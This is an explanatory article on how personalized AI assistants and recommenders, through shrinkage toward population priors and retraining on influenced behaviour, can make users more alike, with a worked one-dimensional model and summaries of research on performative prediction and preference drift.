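# Feedback loops that make users of personalized AI models more alike

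## The loop and the four links it needs

A personalized AI model adapts its output to the person using it. Recommender systems, which rank films, songs or products for each customer, have done this for decades. Chat assistants built on large language models now do it too, some by learning from a user's choices between answers and others by storing notes on past conversations. Any such system has little information about most of its users, and its designers usually fill the gap with patterns learned from everyone else. This can cause problems when the system is later trained on data from people who have already adjusted to its output. If a user with uncommon preferences gets answers that suit the majority and accepts them, her recorded choices look like the majority's and seem to confirm the model's first guess about her.

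In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt described this feedback loop for recommenders, in which a model's outputs affect the behaviour that later trains the model. The training data then mix users' own preferences with the effects of earlier recommendations, a problem they call *algorithmic confounding*. Researchers have mostly measured the parts of the loop separately, often in recommenders or in simulation. The existence of the full loop in a deployed personalized assistant is still an inference from those parts.

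### One user, once round

Suppose a user called Ruth wants terse answers that argue with her. If her plan has a flaw, she wants to read about it in the first sentence. Most people on the same service prefer a warm tone and a bulleted list.

In Ruth's first week the assistant has almost no data on her, so it gives her warm bulleted lists. Occasionally it shows her two answers and asks which is better. Both are warm, and she picks the slightly less warm one. Twice she types "shorter, please", but then she stops asking, because the answers usually contain what she needs and skimming them is quicker. The service's log for the month contains a few choices between warm answers and about forty warm answers that she accepted without comment. After the next update, the model's estimate of her preferences is still warm bulleted lists, but it now appears to be based on her own behavior.

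### How a model estimates what one person likes

A *reward model* takes a question and an answer and returns a score for how much people will like the answer. Developers use it to train or steer an assistant. They fit it to comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of choice:

P(she picks A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

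Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Fitting means adjusting the scores until these probabilities match the choices people made.

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves that if developers pool all users, the fitted probability for a pair of answers equals the share of raters who chose the first. If 80 of 100 raters pick the warm answer, the model treats every user, including Ruth, as 80% likely to pick it. The paper also proves that the error is larger for the minority than for the majority, and that it grows as the majority grows. There is no good way to serve everyone from such a model. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of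 users split 51/49 between two answers. Always serving the more popular one leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, while mixing the two in proportion leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

A *personalized reward model* predicts how much a particular user will like a response. Barreto and colleagues' version scores a response with a weighted sum of learned features, which can be thought of as qualities like length or warmth. All users share the same features, but each has her own weights. Ruth's weight on warmth would be negative. The features stay fixed once learned, so fitting the model to a new user only requires estimating a short list of weights. With artificial raters, about 30 comparisons were enough to replace the average-opinion model with one that fitted the individual.

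Many users will never supply 30 comparisons. For them the model needs a *population prior*, which is what it assumes about a user before it has her data, learned from all users together. Li and colleagues represent each known user as a shared component plus a personal offset, and give a new user only the shared component. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of split and adds a penalty on the size of the personal part, so a user's estimate differs from the population's only as far as her choices provide enough evidence for it. This is *shrinkage*, which moves a user's estimate toward the population average, more strongly the less data she has given. In the simplest case, the estimate is a weighted average of her data and everyone's, and the weight on hers grows with each choice she makes.

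This is reasonable because a handful of clicks is mostly noise. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted personal terms for 60 new users from five comparisons each, accuracy was 1.2 percentage points lower than with the population term alone. The gap closed with more comparisons, up to 50, but adding the personal term never beat using the population term alone. Even for established users with 200 or more comparisons, it gave no reliable improvement. The method did recover strong individual preferences that the researchers planted in the data, though they say it could have missed weaker or differently encoded ones. This matters when inspecting a real system, because a model can have a personal term for every user and still give them all essentially the population's answer.

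How a system borrows from other users also matters. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) had a language model play students who each chose between tutoring styles over 24 questions. Their system learned the distribution of earlier students' preferences and used it as the starting point for each new student. This cut the avoidable loss by about a quarter compared with learning each student from scratch. Two other methods, which model users as scattered around a single learned average, did worse than learning from scratch on a set of eight new student profiles, scoring 23 against 30 on a 100-point scale. Puech and colleagues suspect that the average pulled these students toward a poor fit. One of those methods comfortably beat learning from scratch on two larger and more mixed sets of students, so how well an average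 works as a starting point depends on the population.

### The four links

For Ruth's month to become a self-confirming loop, four things have to hold together.

1. The model's estimate of her lies closer to the majority than she does.
2. That estimate decides what she sees, or what the system chooses for her.
3. Her choices or her tastes move toward it.
4. The system records the moved choices and learns from them as her own preference.

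Shrinkage skews the estimate more or less by design. This isn't necessarily a statistical mistake, because shrinkage can lower the average error over all users while raising it for Ruth. The skew fades with enough informative data on her.

The estimate then has to affect what Ruth sees. Barreto and colleagues illustrate one way this can happen. A language model writes up to 40 candidate answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If Ruth's score for warmth is wrong, the language model may write a terse answer that ranks too low for her to see. Her *exposure* is what she saw before she chose, and in what order, and she cannot choose anything outside it without extra effort.

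Her choices can move for different reasons. The simplest is that both answers she is offered are warm, so she ends up with a warm one even when she picks the less warm of the two. Another is anchoring. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, ran three laboratory experiments, two of which had people rate television programmes immediately after watching them. A displayed predicted rating pulled the viewers' own ratings toward it, in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted the prediction, and the pull depended on how reliable people thought the system was. Her taste itself may also drift. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, explore a mathematical model that assumes each recommendation moves the user's preferences a small fraction of the way toward the recommended item.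 They did not measure this effect in people.

If Ruth keeps rejecting warm answers for terse ones, each rejection adds evidence against the model's first guess, and retraining brings its estimate closer to what she prefers. Retraining on user data therefore entrenches a wrong guess only when the user goes along with it.

Much then depends on what the system records. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a choice reflects only the difference between the two answers shown, and Puech and colleagues apply that rule even to pairs the system selected. When both answers are equally warm, Ruth's click provides no information about warmth, so the estimate stays at its prior value. An accepted answer with no logged alternative is worse, because a naive learning algorithm will count it as evidence that she prefers warmth. OpenAI's help page *Your Year with ChatGPT* states that the company may use chats and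 saved memories to improve its models if the user has the relevant setting on. Such data can therefore reach training, but the page doesn't establish whether anyone treats them as evidence of what the individual user wants.

Ruth's record can also affect other people through the prior. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models writers who each have a personalized assistant. At every step, each assistant becomes a mixture of its previous state, its own user's latest writing, and the average writing of the population. If that average includes text that earlier versions of the assistants have already shifted, the next terse writer starts with a slightly more conventional assistant than Ruth did. In this model, distinct styles can survive indefinitely if personalization is strong enough.

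### Taste, behaviour and the record

Ruth's *taste* is what she would want if every kind of answer were equally easy to get. Her *behaviour* is what she does with the answers she gets. The *record* is what the system stores about that behaviour. Each can change while another stays the same.

In her first month, only her behaviour and the record changed. She still wanted arguments and would have picked one if it had appeared. The record can also change by itself, for instance if engineers decide to log every answer she doesn't delete as a success. If after a year she comes to like the bullets, her taste has changed too. Chaney and colleagues kept users' tastes fixed throughout their simulation, and users' behaviour still grew more alike.

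It is hard to infer people's tastes from their recorded ratings. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* treats the ratings a company observes as a union of true ratings and ratings that the recommender induced, and concludes that nobody can separate the two without strong modelling assumptions. It calls the true ratings "a convenient fiction". More data of the same kind would not help much, because people mostly rate what they chose, and they choose what they expect to like. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) lists this bias alongside the influence of displayed predictions.

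If the assistant's error on Ruth falls over a year, it may have learned her tastes, or she may have become easier to predict. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, analyse users whose tastes move toward content they see and like. In that setting a recommender can do nearly as well as possible while learning very little about anyone, because the users come to fit the content. The algorithm of Lankireddy and colleagues wrongly treats tastes as fixed, yet it often ends up predicting them accurately, partly because they have settled into simpler forms.

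### More alike, narrower, or split into groups

*Homogenization* means that different users become more alike. *Narrowing* means that one user's own choices become less varied, whether or not she becomes more like anyone else. Ruth could end up with the same bulleted answers as her neighbours, which would be homogenization, or with only terse arguments about the four topics she raised in her first week, which would be narrowing.

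Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, measured both how distinctive users' selections were and how much they varied across topics, and found that personalization pushes the two in opposite directions. For 1,000 Facebook users, they asked GPT-4o to choose repeatedly between two pages the user already followed. The *baseline*, the standard for what would have happened without the system, was a random pick from each pair. A generic agent made the users' selections less distinctive by 0.21 standard deviations. Giving the agent a profile of the user reduced that loss to 0.08 but increased the loss of variety across topics from 0.21 to 0.31. These effects are small, and they concern the agent's picks, not changes in the users' own preferences.

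Users' choices can start to narrow when a model offers them a narrower range of options. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a user profile cut GPT-5.4's score for recalling useful items from 87.4 to 34.2. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises the related concern that an assistant fitted to a person's past preferences may hold her to values she would otherwise have outgrown, which could happen even if she stays as different from other people as before.

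The population can also split into groups, with users growing more alike within each group while the groups move apart. In the model of Lankireddy and colleagues, the outcome depends on how strongly the recommender favours its current best guess. When it recommends almost at random, all users drift to the same point. When it follows its guess closely, they gather into clusters around different items. One of their simulations resembles Ruth's case. A user who made only 2% of visits had attributes similar to a frequent visitor's. The system could not tell the two apart, so it sent both the same items and their tastes merged. When the same user made 49% of visits, the system could distinguish them and their tastes diverged. The rare visitor was pulled toward a similar user, who need not be typical of the majority.

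Chaney and colleagues suspect that majority tyranny and the niche echo chamber have the same cause, a system that relies too heavily on its model of the user. Their social harms differ, though. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalization but warns that assistants fitted to each person's beliefs could weaken the common knowledge that public debate needs. When users split into groups, the average similarity over all pairs of users may not show it, because the rise in similarity within groups can cancel out the fall between them.

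### Where an assistant differs from a recommender

A film recommender ranks films that already exist. If it never suggests the one Ruth would love, she can still search the catalogue. An assistant writes the options, so an answer in her style does not exist until the system produces one. But she can ask for it in plain words, which few film services allow, and one firm instruction may give the system more information than a month of clicks. A log of accepted answers cannot show whether unusual users bother to give that instruction and keep giving it.

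An assistant may also act for Ruth, for example by booking a restaurant or picking a film. Its estimate of what she wants then becomes her choice, and her behaviour changes without her being persuaded of anything. If the service stores the booking as her preference, the model learns from its own output as if it were evidence of her taste.

ChatGPT also has two forms of written memory. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, saved memories hold details the user has explicitly asked it to keep, while chat history lets it use other information from past chats, such as a remark about liking Thai food. Since an April 2025 update, described in OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the system has drawn on all past conversations. A saved line reading "be brief and disagree with me" could undo most of the skew in Ruth's estimate. Notes that the system infers are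 riskier because they can close the loop without retraining. If Ruth puts up with warm answers for a week, a summary of that week goes into the next week's prompt as a description of Ruth.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested a memory of roughly this kind. They had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a language model on five consecutive days. One group's model received a running summary of earlier sessions in each new day's prompt, a second group's used an intake survey, and a third group's had neither. Personalization altered some attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information. But how competent, useful and close the assistant seemed to people changed mainly with repeated use, even in the group without personalization. Without the comparison groups, those changes would have looked like effects of the memory.

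## Calculating where the loop settles

Even if all four links hold for Ruth, the loop might shift her recorded choices a little and stop, or it might continue until she no longer wants terse arguments at all. A one-dimensional model is enough to distinguish these outcomes. Its numbers are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic rather than measured from a real system.

Each user's taste can be represented as a point on a line, with the population average at zero. A preference for warm bulleted lists is near zero, and a preference for terse disagreement is far to one side. One unit is the standard deviation of users' initial tastes, so the variance between users, v, starts at 1. Ruth is at 2, further from the average than about 95% of users.

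### The shrinkage formula

Between two updates of the model, a period called a round here, the system collects n observations of Ruth. Each one equals her position plus noise with variance s, because people click carelessly and some questions suit a long answer. The average of n observations has noise variance s/n. The system also knows that users scatter around zero with variance v. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error weights these two pieces of information by the inverse of their variances, which gives:

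estimate = (1 − B) × (average of her observations), where B = s/(s + n·v)

B is the share of Ruth's observed distance that the estimate removes. With s = 3, n = 7 and v = 1, B is 0.3, so the system places her at 1.4 on average. With 70 observations instead of 7, B would be 0.04. B also rises when v falls, because the more alike users are, the less likely it is that any one of them is unusual.

This shrinkage lowers the average squared error across all users from 0.43 to 0.30, but it raises Ruth's from 0.43 to 0.57. It raises the error for anyone whose tastes are more than about 1.56 units from the average, which is about 12% of users if tastes follow a bell curve.

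The penalty that Eldagla and colleagues put on the personal part of their reward model has the same effect as B. Removing it did not improve predictions on their data, so weaker shrinkage doesn't help when the extra observations contain no usable information about the person.

### When her taste stays fixed

Suppose first that Ruth's taste never changes, but her behaviour is a mixture of her taste and what the model last believed about her:

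behaviour = (1 − a) × taste + a × last estimate

The weight *a* covers every reason she might go along with the model, including a narrow choice of answers, anchoring and fatigue. In this example, *a* is 0.4. For simplicity, each update uses only the latest round's data, and the calculation uses averages, leaving out random variation in individual clicks.

The model starts with an estimate of 0. In the first round Ruth behaves like someone at 1.2, and the update puts her at 0.84. In the second round she behaves like someone at 1.54, and the update puts her at 1.08. The process stops when the estimate m reproduces itself. Writing θ for her taste:

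m = (1 − B) × [(1 − a)·θ + a·m]

m = θ × (1 − B)(1 − a) / (1 − a(1 − B))

With these numbers the fraction is 0.42/0.72, so the estimate keeps about 58% of her distance. It would keep 70% if the model had no influence on her. Her behaviour keeps 0.6/0.72, or about 83%. Each round shrinks the gap to the resting point to a(1 − B) = 28% of its previous size, so the loop has nearly settled after four rounds.

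The distortion is therefore bounded. It is also easy to miss, because Ruth's behaviour moves away from the average over these rounds, from 1.2 to 1.67, as the system learns about her. A team watching the log might conclude that no loop exists.

The bound depends heavily on a:

| Weight a on the model's last estimate | Estimate keeps | Recorded behaviour keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 58% | 83% |
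| 0.7 | 41% | 59% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 27% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the service logs its own accepted answers as evidence of what Ruth wants. Her taste no longer enters the log, and each update multiplies the estimate by 0.7, shrinking it toward zero. A log that mixes accepted answers with real choices gives a result somewhere in between, so the choice of what to log can affect the estimate as much as anything in Ruth's psychology.

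So far v has stayed at 1. A team that re-estimates v from behaviour will find users more alike than their tastes are, which will raise B. With a at 0.4, this second loop also settles. B rises from 0.3 to about 0.4, and the estimate keeps a little under half of Ruth's distance.

Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, get a much worse result with fixed tastes. Their assistant also combines a population prior with what the user tells it, but explaining takes effort, and users choose how much to make. People with common tastes accept the default, while people with less common tastes explain what they want. Users in the middle get the output furthest from what they wanted, because their tastes are unusual enough for the default to fit badly but not unusual enough for them to do the work without the assistant. Castro and colleagues describe a "death spiral"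 when the outputs of one round become the prior for the next. The assistant gets harder to steer, some users stop trying to steer it, and the next prior is narrower still.

Two of their assumptions account for the difference. The system learns from finished outputs, as in the last row of the table, and n is no longer constant, because users supply less information as doing so becomes less worthwhile. Ruth did this when she stopped typing "shorter, please". If a team finds that unusual users give fewer instructions each month, the bound from the fixed-taste case no longer applies.

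How much outputs converge depends on the users with the most unusual tastes. Castro and colleagues prove that if everyone uses the assistant and tastes are distributed symmetrically and continuously over a limited range, outputs collapse to a single point in finite time. If the range is unlimited, outputs never fully collapse in finite time, though their variance may still shrink toward zero. If the distribution of tastes has heavy enough tails, the variance of outputs stays infinite. Filtering out rare preferences before training removes the data that limit this convergence.

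### When her taste moves

Now suppose that Ruth's taste itself drifts toward what the model gives her. In each round it closes a fraction c of the gap between her and the estimate. To isolate this effect, let her behaviour follow her taste exactly, so that a is 0. The estimate is then (1 − B)·θ, the gap is B·θ, and

next taste = (1 − c·B) × taste

With c = 0.1 and B = 0.3, her distance from the average is multiplied by 0.97 each round. It halves about every 23 rounds and approaches zero, the only value at which it stops changing.

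Every other user follows the same rule, so after 23 rounds all distances have halved and the variance between users is a quarter of what it was. If the team now re-estimates the prior, B becomes 3/(3 + 7 × 0.25), or about 0.63. The system then drops 63% of what makes a user's choices distinctive, up from 30% at the start. This stronger shrinkage is statistically correct, because users really are more alike. The first guess, that Ruth is probably close to everyone else, has become true because the system acted on it.

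The table shows how much of her original distance Ruth keeps under three ways of handling the data.

| Rounds | Prior never re-estimated | Prior re-estimated every round | Prior fixed, all her past data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 69% | 92% |
| 23 | 50% | 29% | 91% |
| 46 | 25% | 3% | 91% |

Combining the two cases makes the drift faster. If Ruth's behaviour also depends on the last estimate with a weight of 0.4, the estimate is further from her taste, and her distance halves in about 17 rounds even with a fixed prior.

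### What slows the drift

The last column of the table shows the effect of memory. If the system keeps all of Ruth's observations and gives them equal weight, n grows every round and B falls toward zero. Her early choices, made before she drifted, also keep the estimate near her original taste. She loses 8% in the first ten rounds and almost nothing afterwards.

However, a system that gives five-year-old choices the same weight as last week's will be slow to adjust when Ruth changes her mind for her own reasons. Many teams avoid this by using a recent window or discounting old data, but that keeps n small and leaves the feedback loop in place.

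Ruth's taste also has sources outside the assistant, such as her job, her friends and the books she reads. Suppose that in each round these close a fraction g of the gap between her current taste and her original taste. She then settles at g/(g + c·B) of her original distance, which is above zero for any positive g, however small. With g = 0.05, she keeps 62.5% of that distance if the prior stays fixed and about 41% if the team keeps re-estimating it.

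Thejaswi and colleagues find the same thing in their model of writing style when each author has a fixed preferred style. Authors who share one assistant end up with a mixture of their preferred style and the assistant's, and diversity disappears only if they give their own preference no weight. Retraining the shared assistant on the authors' output shifts their common style, but if all authors conform equally, they become no more alike than they would with a frozen assistant.

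*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) develops a general theory of this mixture. In each round, the data are partly a response to the deployed model and partly the result of outside change, with a weight that can vary over time. For an assistant, the weight could shift as people do more of their reading and writing through the system. In the one-dimensional model, g would then fall and c would rise, and Ruth's resting point would move toward the average without any change to the algorithm.

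### What happens when unusual users leave

Ruth may also quit. If the 4.6% of users who are more than 2 units from the average stop using the service, the variance among those who stay drops from 1 to 0.77, and B rises from 0.30 to 0.36. If everyone more than 1.5 units away leaves, about 13% of users, B rises to 0.44. The next person like Ruth then gets a worse first week, even though nobody's taste has changed.

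*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) works out this dynamic for a model that developers keep retraining to minimize average error. In each round, every group of users keeps some members and gains new ones, and a group keeps fewer members when the model's error on that group is higher. The developers then retrain the model on the users who stayed and the newcomers.

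Their simplest example has two groups, at −1 and +1, and a model that must choose a single number for everyone. Zero gives both groups the same error. If one group gets slightly larger, the average moves toward it, the other group's error rises, and more of that other group leave. Whether the groups return to equal size depends on how quickly people leave as their error grows. With squared error and a retention rate of e^(−error), they do not, and the only resting points besides zero are −1 and +1, where the model fits one group perfectly. In a separate simulation, a classifier started with two equally large groups and similar accuracy on both, but after 500 rounds almost no data came from one of them.

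Hashimoto and colleagues also measured retention by having 1,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk retype tweets with an autocomplete tool and say whether they would keep using it. The tweets were in either African-American English or Standard-American English, and the tools were trained on different amounts of each. The researchers used the answers to simulate how the two user groups would grow or shrink. Training that gives extra weight to the examples with the highest error raised retention for the African-American English tweets from 0.70 to 0.85 and slightly lowered it for the other group. The retention figures are stated intentions after one short task, and the later rounds are simulated, so the experiment is stronger evidence for a link between poor service and leaving than for the long-run forecast.

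Castro and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that letting people opt out preserves diversity. In their model, the most unusual users go back to working alone, but their work still enters the next round's training data. This keeps the variance of outputs above a floor, and in simulations homogenization comes and goes in cycles. The results differ because of where the training data come from. An assistant trained on public text still learns from people who have stopped using it, while a personalized reward model trained on its own users' clicks does not. Hashimoto and colleagues' model is therefore probably the closer fit for a personalized assistant.

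### A stable model can still be wrong about her

The fixed-taste case is an instance of the general theory in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which studies predictions that change what they predict. In the paper's example, a bank expects an applicant to default and charges her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The theory maps each possible model to the data that people produce when that model is in use. Retraining means choosing the model with the lowest error on the data produced under the previous one. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model, and *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower error when each is tested on the data produced under it.

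Ruth's estimate of 1.17 is stable in this sense. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model, specifically if ε < γ/β. Here ε is how far the data move per unit of change in the model, γ is how sharply the error curves around its minimum, and β is how quickly the slope of the error changes. If ε is larger, retraining can fail to settle. In one of their examples, people do the opposite of what the model predicts, and the model alternates between 0 and 1 forever. In the one-dimensional model, the corresponding quantity is a(1 − B), which is below 1 whenever B is above zero and a is between 0 and 1, so the fixed-taste case always settles.

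Once retraining stops changing the model and its predictions match users' behaviour, the usual monitoring shows no problem, even though a different model might have lower error. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The coin lands heads 60% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point of forecast above 50 adds a fifth of a point to the chance of heads. The stable forecast is 62.5%, which exactly matches the chance of heads it produces. The forecast with the lowest error is 66.7%. It slightly overstates the chance of heads, but it has lower error because it makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

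Optimizing for accuracy doesn't protect Ruth either. "Stable" and "optimal" both describe the model's error, not what she would have wanted. If the system can lower its error by making her more predictable, the "optimal" model may distort her more than the stable one does.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that under further conditions on the error function, stable and optimal models lie close together when influence is weak. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example with ordinary squared error in which the stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this literature, adds that retraining can settle at different stable points depending on where it starts. If that happens in a deployed assistant, its first prior could have lasting effects even after users have supplied plenty of data.

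*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) applies the same idea to language models trained repeatedly on human feedback. The deployed assistant shapes the data its reward model learns from next, and training that ignores this effect converges to a misaligned equilibrium.

The original theory doesn't cover the case where users' tastes change. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when someone deploys it. But after two years of warm answers, Ruth would respond to the same model differently than she would have in her first week.

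### When users split instead of merging

In the one-dimensional model all users merge because they all drift toward the same average. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* uses a different rule. A user's taste is an arrow of fixed length pointing in some direction, and so is each item. The *affinity* between them is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposed. When a user with taste p sees item q, her taste becomes

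p + η × (affinity of p and q) × q,

rescaled to its original length. The step size η sets how impressionable she is. If she likes the item, her taste turns toward it, and if she dislikes it, her taste turns away.

Suppose the system repeatedly shows a user the same item. Each viewing divides the tangent of the angle between her taste and the item by 1 + η. If she starts 60 degrees away, her affinity is 0.5, and with η = 0.1 it passes 0.9 after 14 viewings. If she starts out disliking the item, her taste turns toward its exact opposite at the same rate.

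Whether the population merges or splits depends on what each person sees. If everyone gets the same item, users gather at two opposite poles, so polarization doesn't require personalization. If each user gets the item closest to her own taste, her taste converges to that item, and users who share a closest item end up with identical tastes. Dean and Morgenstern call this *mode collapse*. If the system had an item for people like Ruth, her taste would stay distinct from the majority's, but she would lose whatever distinguished her from the others who got that item.

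People may also become less impressionable with time. Dean and Morgenstern include a version in which the step size shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of viewings, and users still converge to the item, but more slowly. If c in the one-dimensional model were likewise 0.1 divided by the round number, Ruth would still be drifting after 23 rounds, but she would have kept 89% of her distance instead of 50%.

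*Preference Dynamics* describes how a system can keep a user's tastes roughly stable by picking at random from several items that lie on different sides of them, so that the items' effects cancel on average. The catalogue has to contain suitable items. The system also needs an estimate of the user's original taste, which it must infer while its recommendations are changing that taste. An assistant that writes its own options may be able to supply suitable items more easily than a film service can.

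Other theoretical work describes similar drift. Dean and Morgenstern cite Jiang and colleagues (2019) among earlier models of how recommendations and preferences reinforce each other and produce echo chambers and filter bubbles. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* models users who drift toward recommended content while the recommender adapts to their new preferences, which narrows each user's interests. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) argues that personalizing a language model only replaces one echo chamber for everybody with a small one for each user.

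Small changes to the one-dimensional model can make its users split too. One is to give the prior several centres. If the system has learned that users come in two types, at −2 and +2, it shrinks its estimate of each person toward the nearer type. Someone at 1.5 then moves outward to 2, and the groups tighten without approaching each other. Another change is to have Ruth drift toward answers slightly off her taste but react against answers more than 0.6 units from it. With B at 0.3, the gap exceeds 0.6 for everyone more than 2 units from the average. Those users move further out while everyone else moves in. When the team re-estimates the prior and B rises, the gaps widen, and people who were drifting inward can start to react against the system as well.

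To tell these outcomes apart, a team needs to know what point the system shrinks toward and whether users far from it move closer or further away.

### What a team has to measure

The most important quantity is c, because it determines whether there is any lasting drift. Ruth's distance halves in 23 rounds when c is 0.1 and in about 231 rounds when c is 0.01. If a round is a month, that is about two years and nineteen years, respectively. A short study could easily miss the drift when c is 0.01, and even a c of 0.1 reduces her distance by only 3% in the first month.

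Next is a, the weight of the model's guess in her behaviour. A team can estimate it by randomly varying what similar users see and checking how far their choices follow. (Experiments of this kind have measured the pull in several settings, and the 0.4 used here is not one of their results.) Once the team knows a, it can undo the distortion in the fixed-taste case, because the system has a record of its own last estimate:

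taste = (behaviour − a × last estimate) / (1 − a)

The correction also magnifies noise. When a is 0.4, the noise variance grows by a factor of 1/0.36, so the team needs about 2.8 times as many observations to know Ruth's taste as precisely as it knows her behaviour. The correction becomes useless as a approaches 1.

The n in the formula for B counts only informative observations, and Ruth's first month may have supplied none for warmth. The between-user variance v should come from choices that the system did not shape, such as those from a randomized group or from users' first sessions before any personalization. Estimating v from ordinary logs raised B from 0.30 to 0.63. The team should also check the shrinkage on unusual users by comparing the system's estimates with what those users choose from a wide range of answers.

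Retention has to be broken down by users' distance from the average, since a stable overall rate can hide the loss of many users who are far from the average. The number of explicit instructions per user has to be broken down the same way, for the reason Castro and colleagues give.

Pausing personalization for a few weeks can help tell the cases apart. During the pause, Ruth would choose from a full range of answers, all equally easy to get. If she goes straight back to terse arguments, her behaviour had moved but her taste had not. If she returns slowly, her taste had moved and something outside the assistant is pulling it back, and the speed of her return gives an estimate of g. If she keeps choosing the warm lists, either her taste has moved for good or she would have come to like them anyway. Telling those two apart requires a comparable group of users who never had the personalized assistant.

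## Simulating the loop in recommender systems and choosing a measure

Pausing personalization gives a team only indirect evidence of what Ruth would have wanted without the system. In a simulation, researchers set every user's tastes, so they can compare what users choose with what would have suited them best. But simulated users do only what their programmers tell them. Researchers have mostly simulated recommenders of films, songs and products, and they disagree about whether recommendations make people more alike. Much of the disagreement arises because teams measured different things and used different baselines.

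### A hundred users with fixed tastes

Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving at every step. Twenty numbers describe what each user cares about, and another twenty describe what each item offers. How well the two sets match determines the item's *utility* for her, meaning how much she would get out of it, on a scale from 0 to 1. At each step she picks exactly one item, and she never picks the same one twice. (The paper gives the length of a run as 1,000 steps, but both of its training schedules add up to 100.)

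A user picks the item with the highest value of

(utility she can see in advance) × (position in the list)^(−0.8)

On average, users can see 98% of an item's utility in advance, so they are rarely mistaken about what they would like. Position affects their choices far more, since the item in tenth place has to look more than six times as good as the one in first place before a user will pick it. This gives the recommender a strong influence on behaviour, much like the weight a in the one-dimensional model.

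The researchers compared six ways of ordering the list. The popularity recommender puts the most-chosen items first for everyone. Content filtering recommends items with attributes like those of the user's past choices. Matrix factorization infers a few hidden traits of users and items from records of who chose what. Social filtering favours what a user's friends chose. The last two are included for comparison. One orders items randomly, and the other is an *ideal* recommender that ranks items by each user's true utility, which no real system could know.

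Each recommender ran under two schedules. In the first, users chose from randomly ordered new items for 50 steps, and the system trained once on those choices, then made recommendations for another 50 steps. In the second, the random period lasted ten steps, and the system retrained at each of the remaining 90 on everything recorded so far, so its recommendations repeatedly influenced the data it was later trained on.

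### Counting shared items

To measure how alike two users' choices are, Chaney and colleagues used the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of items both users chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. Suppose Ruth and another user, Ann, have each watched four films and have two in common. Between them they have watched six different films, so their index is 2/6, or 0.33. It would be 0 if they had no films in common and 1 if they had watched the same four.

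The index means little without a baseline. Two users who each picked 100 of the 1,000 items at random would share about ten, for an index of about 0.05. Two users with the same tastes and an ideal recommender would share many more, which would not be a problem. Chaney and colleagues therefore subtracted the index that the same two users would have had under the ideal recommender. A positive result means their choices overlap more than their tastes would explain.

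The simulation paired each user with the user the recommender currently represented as most similar to her. When the system trained only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level soon afterwards and then fell back. When it retrained at every step, overlap rose above the ideal level under every recommender except the random one. It kept rising with further retraining, without a matching gain in utility.

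The two schedules differ in more than retraining. Users spend 90 steps with a trained recommender under the repeated schedule, compared with 50 when the system trains only once. A system that trains once can recommend only items that existed when it was trained, and its users gradually use these up. Some of the extra overlap may therefore come from longer exposure to fresher recommendations, not from training on choices the system had influenced. A cleaner control would retrain just as often, but on choices made by users who saw items in a random order.

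Some users lost more utility than others. Under every algorithm, those who fell furthest short of the ideal also tended to overlap most with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people whose tastes the model represents poorly may lose more utility. Their plot links overlap to lost utility, but it doesn't show how unusual each user's tastes are, so we can't tell from it whether users with unusual tastes lost the most.

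They also used the *Gini coefficient* to measure how unevenly choices were spread over the catalogue. It is 0 when users choose all items equally often and approaches 1 when a few items get nearly all the choices. Matrix factorization and content filtering made users about equally similar to their neighbours, but matrix factorization concentrated choices on fewer items. A team that tracks only bestsellers could therefore miss a rise in similarity between users, or infer one that hasn't happened.

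Because tastes stay fixed throughout, all of these results concern behaviour, and they provide no evidence that recommenders change what people want.

### One changed line of code

Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) tried to replicate this work in *Simulation as Experiment*. Unlike the original work, they first assumed that each user should be paired with the person whose *true* tastes were most similar. This seemed sensible because the pairs would stay the same throughout a run and across all algorithms. The change affected one of hundreds of lines in their code.

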